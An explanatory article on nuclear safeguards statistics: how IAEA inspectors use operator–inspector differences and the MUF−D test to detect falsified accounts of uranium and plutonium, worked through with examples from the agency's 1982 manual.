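# Operator–inspector differences and the MUF−D test for falsified measurements

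## How an inspector checks declared quantities

Nuclear material accountancy is bookkeeping for uranium and plutonium. A plant's operator measures what arrives, what leaves and what is in storage, and declares the figures. An inspector re-measures some of the same items. The inspector usually comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. The gap between the two figures for an item is called an operator–inspector difference. The inspector scales these differences up to the whole plant and adds them to get a statistic called D. Subtracting D from the plant's unexplained balance, known as material unaccounted for (MUF), gives MUF−D, an estimate of all the missing material, however the operator hid it.

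In *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, Burr, Bonner and colleagues compare nuclear safeguards to banking, which also combines guards and vaults with ledgers. Nuclear material is harder to track than money because it can be a powder, liquid, gas or scrap, which has to be weighed, sampled and analysed instead of counted, and each step introduces some error. A national regulator guarding against theft can assume that the plant's records are honest, but an international inspector can't, because the plant itself may be removing material and altering the records to match.

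The operator measures every item because the balance must include a figure for each one. The inspector has limited time on site and often uses portable detectors that pick up gamma rays or neutrons from a drum. These are usually rougher than the operator's instruments, so re-measuring the whole plant would take a long time and produce worse figures. The inspector only needs to find out whether the operator's figures can be trusted, and a random sample is enough for that as long as the operator cannot tell beforehand which items will be in it.

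The operator's and inspector's figures never agree exactly, even when everybody is honest. The inspector has to decide whether they differ by more than measurement error can explain.

### MUF and D

The operator's balance covers the time between two stocktakings. Its result is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = beginning inventory + receipts − shipments − ending inventory

A plant that starts the year with 100 kg, receives 500 kg, ships 480 kg and finds 118 kg at the end has a MUF of 2 kg. In a store of complete fuel assemblies, the operator only has to count, so MUF should be zero and any other value points to a mistake. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, a MUF of exactly zero would be a coincidence, and MUF can also be negative, which is an apparent gain of material.

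Suppose the operator of this plant now takes another 3 kg out of the storage drums. If the operator declares the true ending inventory, it falls to 115 kg and MUF rises to 5 kg, which the operator hopes will pass as measurement error. The current edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) calls this diversion into MUF. The operator could instead falsify the inventory by still declaring 118 kg, so that MUF stays at 2 kg but the drums hold 3 kg less than their labels state. The glossary calls this diversion into D, because the inspector can only find it by measuring the drums and comparing the results with the declared values.

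That comparison goes stratum by stratum. A stratum is a group of similar items that the operator measures in the same way, such as all drums of one powder. For each item in the sample, the inspector takes the declared value minus the inspected value. The average of these differences in stratum k, written d_k, times the number of items N_k in the stratum, gives the stratum's total D_k. The strata then go together with the signs they have in MUF:

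D_k = N_k × d_k

D = Σ A_k D_k, where A_k is +1 for beginning inventory and receipts, and −1 for shipments and ending inventory

This is the definition in the IAEA's 1982 manual of safeguards statistics, to which the statisticians J. L. Jaech and R. Avenhaus contributed much of the work. The 2022 glossary defines the same thing more briefly as the differences found in a sample, projected onto a stratum or the whole accounting area. Its formula for MUF is unchanged.

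The drums in the example belong to the ending inventory, so their stratum has a sign of −1. Declared minus inspected is +3 kg, which makes D −3 kg and MUF−D 5 kg, the same as it would be without falsification. D is also negative when an operator understates receipts or overstates shipments or waste. Any falsification that covers for missing material makes D negative, and a negative D means that the declared MUF is too low.

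Theory also supports adding up the differences in this way. The IAEA cites a proof in the manual that D gives the best possible chance of detection when an operator falsifies every item in a stratum by the same amount. In 1982 nobody had an exact solution for uneven falsification, but the agency expected, without proof, that D would come close to the best there too.

### Why the inspector compares item by item

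The manual includes a worked example with 22 cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the compound in which enrichment plants handle uranium. A shipper and a receiver each measured all 22, but the mathematics is the same for an operator and an inspector. Each party weighed a cylinder's contents, determined the percentage of uranium in them and the percentage of U-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in the uranium, and multiplied the three figures. For the first cylinder, the shipper calculated 107.88 lb of U-235 and the receiver 108.18 lb.

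The cylinders each hold between about 78 and 108 lb of U-235. If an inspector measured five at random and scaled their average up to all 22, the estimated total would have a standard deviation (the usual measure of scatter) of about 104 lb from the choice of cylinders alone. That is roughly the content of a whole cylinder, so the inspector might miss the loss of one, let alone the removal of a little from each.

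Pairing gets rid of this scatter. For any one item,

declared value = true content + operator's error

inspected value = true content + inspector's error

and when the inspector subtracts the second line from the first, the true content drops out. Only the two errors remain, plus any falsification. In the 22 cylinders the differences run from −0.43 lb to +0.51 lb. The same five cylinders, compared with their declared values and scaled up, would give a total difference whose standard deviation from the luck of the draw is about 2.9 lb instead of 104.

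Pairing requires the operator to have a figure for each item. Where a plant has no such figures, the inspector must judge the balance from the sampled items alone, and the full variation between items again adds to the uncertainty. Pairing also does not remove the error from taking a small sample of powder from a drum that is not quite uniform, unless both parties analyse the same sample.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

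The disagreement to expect between unfalsified measurements depends on how many of them share an error. The manual illustrates this with six uranium oxide pellets of nominally the same composition. One laboratory analyses three of them in a single session, and a second laboratory analyses the other three in three separate sessions. Each result is the sum of the nominal uranium content and five deviations, one each for the analytical method, the laboratory, the session, the pellet and the individual analysis.

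The pellet and analysis deviations are random errors. They take a new value each time, so they average out over many measurements. The method deviation is a systematic error. It has the same value for all six results because both laboratories use the same method, and measuring more pellets that way would not change it. Laboratory and session deviations affect some of the results and not others, and safeguards statisticians call these short-term systematic errors. The classification depends on the data set rather than the instrument. With only the first three results, all from one laboratory in one session, the laboratory and session deviations would be fully systematic.

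The glossary has kept all of these terms. It adds that a long-term systematic error also goes by the name of bias.

The difference matters most when the inspector adds up many items. If N items each carry a random error with standard deviation r and all share a systematic error with standard deviation s, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of their total is

N r² + N² s²

If r and s are both 0.1 kg, the total for 100 drums has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 kg and a systematic error with a standard deviation of 10 kg. The IAEA manual's rule is to square random errors before adding them, and to add systematic errors before squaring.

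For a stratum of which the inspector re-measures n items, the variance of D_k is accordingly

N² (r² / n + s²)

where r² and s² now each combine the operator's and the inspector's contributions. A larger sample shrinks the first term and does nothing to the second, so there is a detection floor, a smallest missing amount that no sample size can get below. Recalibrating the instruments helps somewhat. The IAEA warned in 1982 that it was faulty reasoning to expect even extensive recalibration to eliminate systematic error, because every calibration rests on a standard whose own value is slightly uncertain.

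D contains the errors of both the operator and the inspector. If systematic errors dominate and the two parties' errors are about equal in size, the variance of D is twice that of MUF. Shared errors are an exception that appears to favour the inspector. If both parties make the same error, for example because they draw samples by the same flawed procedure, it cancels in D but not in MUF.

### How large a difference is too large

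The inspector starts by assuming that nothing is missing. The quantity under test (MUF, MUF−D, or D with its sign reversed) then varies around zero with some standard deviation σ. Because it is the sum of many separate errors, its distribution is approximately normal. Burr and colleagues cite this approximate normality to justify the usual practice of raising an alarm when a balance exceeds two to three standard deviations.

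A test for losses alone is one-sided, meaning it signals only when the result is above a threshold. The inspector sets the threshold by choosing the false alarm probability α, the chance of a signal when nothing is missing. The threshold is z(1−α)σ, where z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For α = 5%, the threshold is 1.645σ.

Now let an amount M be missing. The whole distribution moves up by M, and the test signals whenever M plus the measurement error exceeds the threshold. The detection probability, written 1−β because β is the chance of missing the loss, is therefore the probability that a standard normal variable stays below M/σ − z(1−α). Setting this expression equal to z(1−β) and solving for M gives

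M = (z(1−α) + z(1−β)) σ

With a 5% false alarm probability and a 95% detection probability, M is (1.645 + 1.645)σ = 3.29σ. The multiples for some other choices are:

| False alarm probability | 50% detection | 90% detection | 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64σ | 2.93σ | 3.29σ |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 3.61σ | 3.97σ |

A loss equal to the threshold goes undetected half the time, and the chance of detection falls quickly for smaller losses. At a false-alarm probability α of 5%, a loss of one σ sets off the alarm only about one time in four. Lowering the threshold would catch more losses but also cause more false alarms, each of which means investigating an honest plant. According to the IAEA glossary, α is generally small, for instance 1%.

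A signal does not prove diversion, because pipes and vessels may hold unmeasured material, someone may have copied a number wrongly, or the assumed error variances may be too small. Statistics can establish only that a loss exceeds what measurement error can explain. In the manual, the IAEA called this relatively straightforward, but called it "quite a different problem" to tell an innocent loss from a diversion.

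The choice of M depends on how much material a weapon might require. The IAEA uses significant quantities, which its glossary defines as the approximate amounts of nuclear material for which one cannot exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device. They are 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% U-235 or more) and 75 kg of U-235 in uranium below that level. These values include an allowance for material lost in conversion and manufacturing, and the glossary warns against confusing them with critical masses. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, rejects the common description of them as the minimum needed for a bomb.

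By the power formula, detecting 8 kg of plutonium with 95% probability at a 5% false alarm rate requires σ to be at most 8 / 3.29, or 2.4 kg. For 75 kg of U-235, the limit is almost 23 kg. The glossary lists 1% as the expected relative standard deviation when a plutonium reprocessing plant closes its balance. If that means 1% of the plutonium passing through, σ reaches 2.4 kg after about 240 kg, and a plant that processes more than that in one balance period cannot meet the target from a single balance.

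### The result for the 22 cylinders

Since the receiver measured all 22 cylinders, D in the manual's example is the sum of the 22 differences. It is −3.48 lb of U-235, or about 0.16% of the declared total of 2,116.42 lb. D is negative because the receiver found slightly more than the shipper had stated.

The variance of D is 14.60 lb², from three sources:

| Source of error | Variance (lb²) |
|---|---|
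| Systematic errors common to all 22 cylinders | 8.56 |
| Errors in analyses that a group of cylinders shares | 5.99 |
| Errors in the single weighings | 0.05 |

The middle row exists because neither party analysed every cylinder separately. The cylinders fall into six groups, and each party applied one uranium percentage and one U-235 percentage to all the cylinders in a group. An error in such an analysis is random from one group to the next but hits every cylinder within a group alike. One can see it in the data. In five of the groups every single difference is negative, and in the remaining one, with five cylinders, every difference is positive and they add up to +2.07 lb. The receiver's U-235 analysis alone accounts for about 5.0 of the 5.99. (The manual's table gives the relative error of that analysis as 0.00025, but its calculation uses 0.0025. With the smaller value σ would be 3.10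 lb, and the conclusion below would stand.)

The standard deviation of D is the square root of 14.60, or 3.82 lb, so D is 0.91 standard deviations below zero. A difference at least this large in either direction would arise by chance in more than a third of such comparisons, so it is not significant. If the shipper's figures were an operator's declared receipts and the receiver's were the inspector's measurements, a negative D would be in the suspicious direction, but a one-sided test at 5% would still not signal, because D would have to be below −6.28 lb.

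That conclusion depends on classifying the errors correctly. If an analyst used the same error sizes but treated every error as independent from one cylinder to the next, the standard deviation would be 1.41 lb instead of 3.82 lb. The same D would then lie almost 2.5 standard deviations from zero, and an honest shipper would come under suspicion. The same mistake can also misdirect extra effort. For example, weighing every cylinder ten times would reduce the standard deviation by less than 0.01 lb.

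By the power formula, a comparison with σ = 3.82 lb detects a discrepancy of 12.6 lb, or 5.7 kg of U-235, with 95% probability at a 5% false alarm rate. The uranium here is low-enriched, so the significant quantity is 75 kg, well above this. If both parties eliminated their group and weighing errors, systematic error would still keep the detectable discrepancy at 9.6 lb, or 4.4 kg. This hardly matters for one consignment, but it matters more at plants that handle more material, because systematic error grows in proportion to the amount of material while the significant quantity stays the same.

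## One hundred missing units in an error-free balance

MUF, D and MUF−D are easiest to follow in a plant with no measurement error. The IAEA's 1982 manual describes such a plant, where an inspector re-measures every item, also without error. The plant starts the period with 1,000 units of material, receives 500, ships 800 (including waste) and ends with 700, so MUF is zero.

Now 100 units go missing, leaving 600 at the end. The manual works through five ways the operator could account for this. For planning purposes, it assumes that the operator put any wrong figure in the plant's records to hide a diversion. Such a figure may well be an honest mistake, but an inspection has to work even in the worst case.

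### Five sets of books

In *Statistical Investigations for an Optimal Evaluation of Data in International Safeguards*, Beedgen reduces the diverter's options to diversion into MUF and falsification. The manual's cases include both and some mixtures of them.

In the first three cases, the operator removes the 100 units from the beginning inventory after the inspector has verified it, so the declaration of 1,000 units is true. The operator can then declare the 600 units that remain at the end. Every declared value agrees with what the inspector finds, so D is zero, but MUF rises to 100.

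The operator can instead declare an ending inventory of 700 units. MUF is then zero, but the inspector finds only 600 units, so D is −100.

The operator can also spread the falsification, declaring shipments of 820 instead of 800 and an ending inventory of 630 instead of 600. MUF is then 50 and D is −20 − 30 = −50. This helps the operator because no figure is very wrong. The two overstatements are 2.5% and 5%, whereas declaring an ending inventory of 700 overstates it by almost 17%.

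The last two cases start with a false beginning inventory. The operator declares 900 of the 1,000 units, and the other 100 can leave later without causing a gap in the balance, since 900 + 500 − 800 − 600 = 0. But the inspector finds 1,000 units at the start, so D is −100.

An operator who worries about this discrepancy might understate the ending inventory too, recording 560 units instead of 600, and blame both differences on instruments that read low. This changes D to −100 + 40 = −60 but raises MUF to 40.

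| What the operator does | Beginning inventory | Receipts | Shipments | Ending inventory | MUF | D | MUF−D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifies nothing | 1,000 | 500 | 800 | 600 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Overstates ending inventory | 1,000 | 500 | 800 | 700 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Overstates shipments and ending inventory | 1,000 | 500 | 820 | 630 | 50 | −50 | 100 |
| Understates beginning inventory | 900 | 500 | 800 | 600 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
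| Understates both inventories | 900 | 500 | 800 | 560 | 40 | −60 | 100 |

The four columns after the first show declared amounts. The true amounts are 1,000, 500, 800 and 600 in every row.

The more convincing the operator makes the excuse in the last row, the larger the MUF the operator has to accept. An instrument that reads 10% low at the start should also read 10% low at the end, so the operator would have to declare an ending inventory of 540 units and accept a MUF of 60. If the operator understated both inventories by the full 100 units, D would be zero and MUF would be 100, the same as with honest books. The inspector could not tell from D that two of the four figures were false and would have to test the strata separately. The manual includes such tests among its supplementary checks.

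### Why MUF−D is always 100

Let T_k be the true amount in stratum k and f_k the falsification, meaning the declared amount minus the true one. The operator declares T_k + f_k, and with the signs A_k from the balance equation,

MUF = Σ A_k (T_k + f_k) = Σ A_k T_k + Σ A_k f_k

The first sum is what really was there at the start plus what really came in, minus what really went out and what really remains. Since material does not vanish, this is the missing amount, L. The second sum is the net effect of all the falsifications, F. So

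MUF = L + F

The inspector measures T_k in each stratum. Declared minus inspected is therefore f_k, and adding up the strata gives

D = Σ A_k f_k = F

MUF−D = L + F − F = L

In the third row of the table, for example, L is 100 and F is −50. The proof holds for falsifications in any number of strata and in either direction, even if some of the falsified figures have nothing to do with the loss.

The result also follows more directly, because subtracting D replaces each declared value with the inspected one, so MUF−D is the balance the inspector would get from the inspector's measurements alone. Goldman and Beedgen (1982), in *The Use of (D,MUF) and Maximum-Likelihood Methods for Detecting Falsification and Diversion*, begin from this point. In their model, the operator's balance averages the loss minus the amount falsification hides, the inspector's balance averages the whole loss, and D is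 the difference between the two balances.

With real instruments, the manual applies the same results to the expected values of the statistics. Measurement errors that average zero do not change the expected value of MUF−D, but a bias in the inspector's instruments does, because D measures only the difference between the two parties' figures and the inspector has to assume that the operator's are wrong. If the inspector's instrument read 1% high on the ending inventory alone, the inspector would find 606 units instead of 600 and underestimate the loss by 6.

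### Measuring only some of the items

A random sample also leaves the expected value at L, because the expected average difference in the sample equals the average difference in the whole stratum. A single inspection can still give a very different result, even with perfect instruments.

Suppose the ending inventory of 700 units is declared as 70 drums of 10 units each, but ten of the drums are empty. The inspector opens seven drums at random. Each empty drum in the sample adds 10 units to the sample's total difference, which becomes 100 units when scaled up to all 70 drums. MUF−D can therefore only be 0, 100, 200 and so on. It is 0 in about 32% of samples, 100 in about 42% and higher in the rest. The average is 100, but the standard deviation is about 88. If the operator had taken the same small amount from every drum, every sample would give exactly 100.

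The scatter comes from the falsification and would be zero if the records were unfalsified. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, a 1987 conference paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes this effect and adds that the distribution can be far from normal. An inspector who assumes a normal distribution and the standard deviation for unfalsified records can therefore greatly overestimate the probability of detection.

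### Why MUF or D alone is not enough

The operator chooses F. MUF is L + F, so the operator can make it zero with falsifications that add up to −L, as in the second and fourth rows of the table. D equals F, so the operator can make it zero by falsifying nothing, whatever the loss. MUF and D can both be zero only if L is zero.

This suggests that an inspector could test both. Avenhaus (1981), in *Nuclear Material Accountancy and Data verification (The MUF-D-Problem)*, describes this as the generally agreed procedure. The inspector first tests whether the operator's data differ significantly from the inspection results. If they do not, the inspector uses the operator's data for the balance and tests whether its MUF is significant.

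In an error-free plant, testing MUF and D separately would work as well as testing MUF−D alone, because any nonzero value would expose the operator. With measurement errors, each test has to allow some deviation from zero, and the operator can split the loss so that each part stays within the allowed range. In an example from Goldman and Beedgen, the operator's and inspector's balances each have a standard deviation of 1 kg. The operator's balance shows 1 kg missing and the inspector's shows 3 kg. MUF is therefore one standard deviation above zero. D is −2 kg, and its standard deviation is 1.41 kg because it contains both parties' errors, so D is only 1.4 standard deviations below zero. With an overall false alarm probability of 5%, the pair of tests does not raise an alarm.

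MUF−D in this example is 3 kg. In Goldman and Beedgen's model, it has the same standard deviation as the inspector's balance, 1 kg, so it is three standard deviations above zero, far more than the 1.645 that a one-sided test at 5% requires. They use a likelihood-ratio test instead, which also signals here. It compares how well the data fit an honest plant with how well they fit some combination of loss and falsification.

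### Where the proof stops working

The proof requires the inspector to measure the true amount T_k in each stratum, which is possible only if the operator presents the material. The manual therefore limits the term "data falsification" to cases where the material is available for verification, and it calls other strategies inadmissible. In its example, an operator removes 100 units from the beginning inventory before offering it for inspection. The balance would not reveal the removal, and the manual comments that "Material not made available for inspection is clearly not safeguarded."

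The same thing can happen with a delivery. A supplier sends 500 units, and the operator takes out 100 on arrival, before the inspector sees them. The operator declares receipts of 400, and the inspector measures 400. With shipments of 800 and a true ending inventory of 600,

MUF = 1000 + 400 − 800 − 600 = 0

D = 0

MUF−D = 0

although 100 units are gone. If the inspector had measured the delivery before the operator opened it, the same declaration of 400 would have made D −100.

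The supplier's records can close this gap, because they still show 500 units. Checking the operator's figure against them is a shipper–receiver comparison, like the one for the 22 cylinders. The manual lists this as an additional check for operators who do not keep to the admissible strategies. A dishonest supplier could agree to declare 400 units, but since 500 left its plant, 100 would be missing from its own balance, where an inspector can look for them.

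Removal after verification is less of a problem for inventories. In the first three rows of the table, the operator removes material from the beginning inventory after verification, and the loss still appears because the inspector measures what is left at the end. If the operator takes material from the ending inventory after verification, the loss appears in the next period's balance.

Shipments are different because they do not return to the plant. An operator could let the inspector verify 800 units for shipment, then remove 100 and ship 700. The plant's balance would close with D at zero, and only the recipient would find the shortfall. A seal on the containers would reveal the tampering. The manual describes such containment and surveillance measures as important but leaves them out of its calculations, which cover only material accountancy.

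The manual also defines shipments strictly, counting only those the operator declares to the inspector. Material sent to a secret facility is therefore part of the missing amount. If it counted as a shipment, an operator who declared 800 units and secretly sent out another 100 would have understated shipments by 100, making D +100. With otherwise honest books MUF is also 100, so MUF−D would be zero and would not show the loss.

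Finally, the declared values that the inspector compares item by item must be the ones that go into MUF. Suppose that the operator labels every drum in the ending inventory correctly, for a total of 600 units, but enters 700 in the balance. The false total makes MUF zero, and D is zero because every drum matches its label. Re-measuring drums would not reveal the false total, so inspectors have to add up the figures again. Under the manual, they should check all stratum subtotals and the calculation of MUF, normally without sampling. They also compare the plant's records with the reports the IAEA has received and count the items to check the number on the list.

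For the full range of strategies, the manual refers to earlier work at the IAEA. In *Quantifying Scenarios to Check Statistical Procedures*, Beetle (1976) examined how the averages of twelve accounting statistics change under sixty diversion scenarios. He found that an inspector does not need all twelve and identified a smallest group in which at least one average changes under every scenario.

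## A low-enriched uranium fuel plant: calculating the test

With real instruments, MUF−D still equals the missing amount on average, but a single result can be well above or below it. To judge a result, the inspector needs the standard deviation of MUF−D. The IAEA's 1982 manual calculates this for a plant that makes low-enriched uranium powder into fuel pellets. Over one balance period, the plant receives 240,000 kg of uranium as powder and ships 238,800 kg as pellets and 1,200 kg as solid waste. At both stocktakings it also holds dirty scrap and grinder sludge, the residue from grinding pellets to size.

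| Stratum | Sign in MUF | Uranium (kg) | Containers | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powder received | + | 240,000 | 12,000 | 36 |
| Pellets shipped | − | 238,800 | 47,760 | 100 |
| Solid waste shipped | − | 1,200 | 2,770 | 10 |
| Scrap, beginning | + | 7,200 | 1,800 | 18 |
| Sludge, beginning | + | 4,000 | 800 | 16 |
| Scrap, ending | − | 7,200 | 1,800 | 18 |
| Sludge, ending | − | 4,000 | 800 | 16 |

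The inspector re-measures 214 of 67,730 containers, or about one in 316. (The manual also designs an inspection of this plant with other sample sizes, which give other variances.)

### The variance of D

The random errors come first. In the powder stratum, the operator's scale has a random error of 0.0658% per weighing. Drawing a sample of powder adds 0.0531% and analysing it 0.0433%. The inspector's 36 containers come from 12 batches. The operator took five samples from each batch and analysed each of them once, so 36 weighings, 60 samples and 60 analyses by the operator enter the comparison. They contribute

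240,000² × (0.000658²/36 + 0.000531²/60 + 0.000433²/60) = 1,143 kg²

to the variance of D. The operator weighed the other 11,964 containers too, but those weighings don't help here because the inspector has nothing to compare them with. The inspector's errors are the same size, but the inspector takes only two samples per batch and analyses each twice. With 24 samples and 48 analyses, the inspector's contribution is 1,594 kg².

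The same calculation for all seven strata gives 5,715 kg² from the operator and 13,579 kg² from the inspector, a total of 19,294 kg². Scrap and sludge account for more than two thirds of the total, although they make up less than 5% of the uranium in the balance. Sludge is so uneven that a single sample has a random error of about 4%.

For systematic errors, the analyst adds before squaring, so amounts with opposite signs in MUF offset each other. The operator weighs all the scrap and sludge on one scale, so the amount exposed to that scale's systematic error is

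7,200 + 4,000 − 7,200 − 4,000 = 0 kg

and the error drops out. The random errors in the same four strata do not cancel, because squaring them first removes the minus signs.

The inspector benefits from this rule by using one scale for everything. The scale's systematic error of 0.0439% amounts to 105 kg on the powder received, but the same percentage error applies to the pellets, so the two errors mostly cancel. What remains is 0.0439% of the 1,200 kg difference between the two strata, or about half a kilogram. The operator weighs powder and pellets on different scales, whose systematic errors are independent and contribute 11,101 and 1,746 kg² to the variance.

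Waste contributes 6,896 of the 10,152 kg² of long-term systematic variance on the inspector's side, a surprisingly large share for 1,200 kg of uranium. The inspector measures the waste from outside the container with a systematic error of 6.92%, or 83 kg. The systematic error in the inspector's analysis of all 238,800 kg of pellets is only 39 kg. The operator's side contributes another 41,332 kg², which brings the total to 51,484 kg².

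### Sending samples to several laboratories

The inspector sends the samples to laboratories, each of which has its own systematic error. For powder, this error has a standard deviation of 0.0544%. If one laboratory analysed all the powder samples, the error would apply to the full 240,000 kg and its variance would be 17,046 kg². With two laboratories, each error applies to 120,000 kg and the errors are independent, so the total variance is half as large. The inspector splits the pellet samples among three laboratories, which reduces the variance from this error to a third of what it would be with one.

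The IAEA gives the overall effect as 15,215 kg², compared with 32,584 kg² with a single laboratory. About 1,500 kg² of the 15,215 kg² arises because the inspector sends all the beginning scrap samples to one laboratory but divides the ending scrap samples between two, so the laboratories' errors no longer cancel between the two stocktakings. Using one laboratory for all the scrap and sludge would avoid this, as long as that laboratory's error stayed the same throughout the period.

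The variance of D is now complete:

V(D) = 19,294 + 15,215 + 51,484 = 85,993 kg²

Its standard deviation is 293 kg of uranium.

### Why MUF−D varies less than D

The variance of MUF is smaller. The operator's systematic errors contribute the same 41,332 kg², but random errors contribute only 3,678 kg² because MUF uses all of the operator's measurements. The total is 45,010 kg², which gives a standard deviation of 212 kg.

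When two quantities are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. An inspector who treated MUF and D as independent would get 131,003 kg² for MUF−D, or a standard deviation of 362 kg. The correct variance is 40,983 kg², which is less than that of either MUF or D.

The IAEA derives this from a simple plant with one stratum of receipts and one of shipments. Suppose that the receipts consist of N items and the inspector re-measures n of them. For an item with true content X_i, the operator and the inspector find

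operator: x_i = X_i + θ + Δ + ε_i

inspector: y_i = X_i + θ + ψ + η_i

Here θ is a systematic error that both commit. Δ is the operator's own systematic error and ψ the inspector's, while ε_i and η_i are their random errors. All have an average of zero and are independent of each other. If nothing is missing, the receipts contribute these errors:

MUF: Nθ + NΔ + (sum of all N ε_i)

D: NΔ − Nψ + (N/n) × (sum of ε_i − η_i over the n sampled items)

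The term NΔ is in both lines, so it disappears when the inspector subtracts D from MUF. What remains is

MUF−D: Nθ + Nψ + (sum of all ε_i) − (N/n) × (sum of sampled ε_i) + (N/n) × (sum of sampled η_i)

Squaring the standard deviations gives the variances:

V(MUF) = N²σ_θ² + N²σ_Δ² + Nσ_ε²

V(D) = N²σ_Δ² + N²σ_ψ² + (N²/n)(σ_ε² + σ_η²)

V(MUF−D) = N²σ_θ² + N²σ_ψ² + N(N/n − 1)σ_ε² + (N²/n)σ_η²

The shipments add terms of the same form, with their own numbers of items and error sizes. Their minus sign disappears in the squaring. Writing V0 for the variance of the shared errors, the sum of N²σ_θ² over both strata, one can check term by term that

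V(MUF−D) = V(D) − V(MUF) + 2V0

The factor 2 is needed because V0 should appear once in the result, but V(D) does not contain it and subtracting V(MUF) leaves −V0.

The general formula for the variance of a difference, V(MUF) + V(D) − 2cov(MUF, D), must give the same value. Solving for the covariance yields

cov(MUF, D) = V(MUF) − V0

If there are no shared errors, the covariance of MUF and D equals the variance of MUF, so MUF and MUF−D are uncorrelated. D is the difference between these two quantities, so its variance is the sum of theirs, which makes D the noisiest of the three.

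When the inspector re-measures every item (n = N), the operator's random errors cancel too. MUF−D is then the inspector's own material balance, so only the inspector's errors and the shared errors remain. With a smaller sample, some of the operator's random error remains because its average in the sample differs from its average in the whole stratum.

In the fuel plant V0 is zero. Both parties use the same sampling technique, but it contributes no systematic error to the uranium balance. The variances in kg² then break down as follows:

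| Source of error | MUF | D | MUF−D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, random | 3,678 | 5,715 | 2,037 |
| Operator, systematic | 41,332 | 41,332 | 0 |
| Inspector, random | 0 | 13,579 | 13,579 |
| Inspector's laboratories | 0 | 15,215 | 15,215 |
| Inspector, long-term systematic | 0 | 10,152 | 10,152 |
| Total | 45,010 | 85,993 | 40,983 |

The correlation between MUF and D is 0.72, and the standard deviation of MUF−D is 202 kg of uranium. With a 5% false alarm probability, the test raises an alarm when MUF−D exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, or 333 kg. The power formula gives the inspector a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 666 kg, about 0.28% of the powder received.

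A larger sample would improve this only moderately. Even if the inspector took enough measurements to average out all random errors, the laboratory and long-term systematic errors would leave a variance of 25,367 kg² and a detection floor of 524 kg. The alarm threshold also depends on the number of laboratories, and would be 397 kg with one instead of four.

The operator's systematic errors have no effect on the MUF−D threshold, which is useful because the operator may be careless or misstate them. The IAEA's accountancy standard for uranium fuel plants allows MUF a standard deviation of 0.3% of throughput, which is 720 kg here. A plant could be less than a third as precise as this one and still meet the standard. At that limit, a test of MUF would signal only above 1,184 kg. If the extra error came entirely from the operator's systematic errors, the MUF−D threshold would still be 333 kg.

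Systematic errors that both parties share raise the threshold because they remain in MUF−D. If both parties' sampling of the pellets introduced a common systematic error of 0.1%, V0 would be about 57,000 kg², D would be no more variable than before, and the threshold for MUF−D would rise from 333 to 515 kg.

### The same test for U-235

An operator could take enriched uranium and replace it with the same weight of depleted uranium, which contains less U-235 than natural uranium. The uranium balance would still close, so inspectors also have to check the enrichment. The significant quantity for this type of plant is 75 kg of U-235.

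The powder received contains 6,759 kg of U-235. The inspector checks its enrichment with a portable gamma detector that has a systematic error of 0.4%. For the powder alone, this would amount to 27 kg, enough to make the test much weaker. But the inspector uses the same detector for everything else in the plant except the waste, so most of the error cancels between the positive and negative amounts in the material balance. The error applies to a net amount of only about 36 kg of U-235, so its effect is about 0.14 kg. The waste also contains 36 kg of U-235, but the inspector measures it with a systematic error of 6%, which produces a larger error of 2.2 kg.

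The operator's balance depends on similar cancellations. The plant does not change the uranium's enrichment, so the operator uses the supplier's enrichment figures for both the powder and the pellets. An error in one of these figures then affects only the difference between what came in and what went out. The operator also measures the pellets' enrichment, but only as a check. If the operator entered these measurements in the books, the standard deviation of the U-235 MUF would rise from 5.98 to 11.04 kg with no change in the plant or its instruments.

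With the supplier's figures in the books, V(MUF) is 35.72 kg² and V(D) is 69.40 kg². V0 is again zero, so

V(MUF−D) = 69.40 − 35.72 = 33.68 kg²

The standard deviation is 5.80 kg and the alarm threshold is 9.55 kg. A loss of 19 kg has a 95% chance of detection, so the test comfortably meets the 75 kg goal. This result assumes the operator spreads any falsification evenly. To find a few completely emptied containers, the inspector has to make quicker checks on many more items.

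### What a result of 33 kg means

The IAEA continues the example with a MUF of 21.22 kg of U-235 and a D of −11.36 kg. MUF is 3.6 standard deviations above zero, far too many to be explained by measurement error. D is 1.4 standard deviations below zero and would have to be below −13.7 kg to be significant at the 5% level. An inspector who tested D first would find no significant disagreement and would then use the operator's MUF.

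MUF−D is 32.58 kg, about one and a half times MUF. Its 95% confidence interval is 21.2 to 44.0 kg, or 1.96 standard deviations either side. If the assumed error sizes are correct, intervals calculated this way contain the true missing amount in 95% of inspections. The interval calculated from MUF alone would be 9.5 to 32.9 kg, but it does not allow for the possibility that the operator's figures are biased or false.

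The whole interval lies above zero and well below 75 kg. The IAEA concludes that material is unaccounted for but that the amount is considerably smaller than the goal quantity. A wider interval could have included both zero and 75 kg, and the inspector would have learned very little. However, the result covers only one balance period, and if the plant lost 33 kg in every period, the total would exceed 75 kg in the third.

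The interval also doesn't show whether the cause is innocent. Clerical mistakes, for instance, change MUF, but its variance doesn't include them. In a separate example for the same plant, the IAEA supposes that inspectors check 989 items and find 16 calculation mistakes. One is an error of 0.228 kg among 15 containers of scrap, and scaling it up to the unchecked containers gives 27 kg. The estimate from all 16 is that mistakes have made the uranium MUF 212 kg too low, with an interval from 580 kg too low to 156 kg too high. This second interval includes zero, so the mistakes may well balance out, but they cause almost as much uncertainty as all the operator's measurements.

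### Larger plants and less precise instruments

The IAEA's plant has very good instruments. In *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation* (1981), Reardon, Mullen and Harms studied model plants whose measurements are only about as good as the international standard requires. They worked at Pacific Northwest Laboratory, as part of a US programme of technical assistance to the IAEA. The model plants process 200, 400 or 600 tonnes of uranium a year. They convert uranium hexafluoride to powder and make the powder into pellets, which go into fuel rods and then into fuel assemblies.

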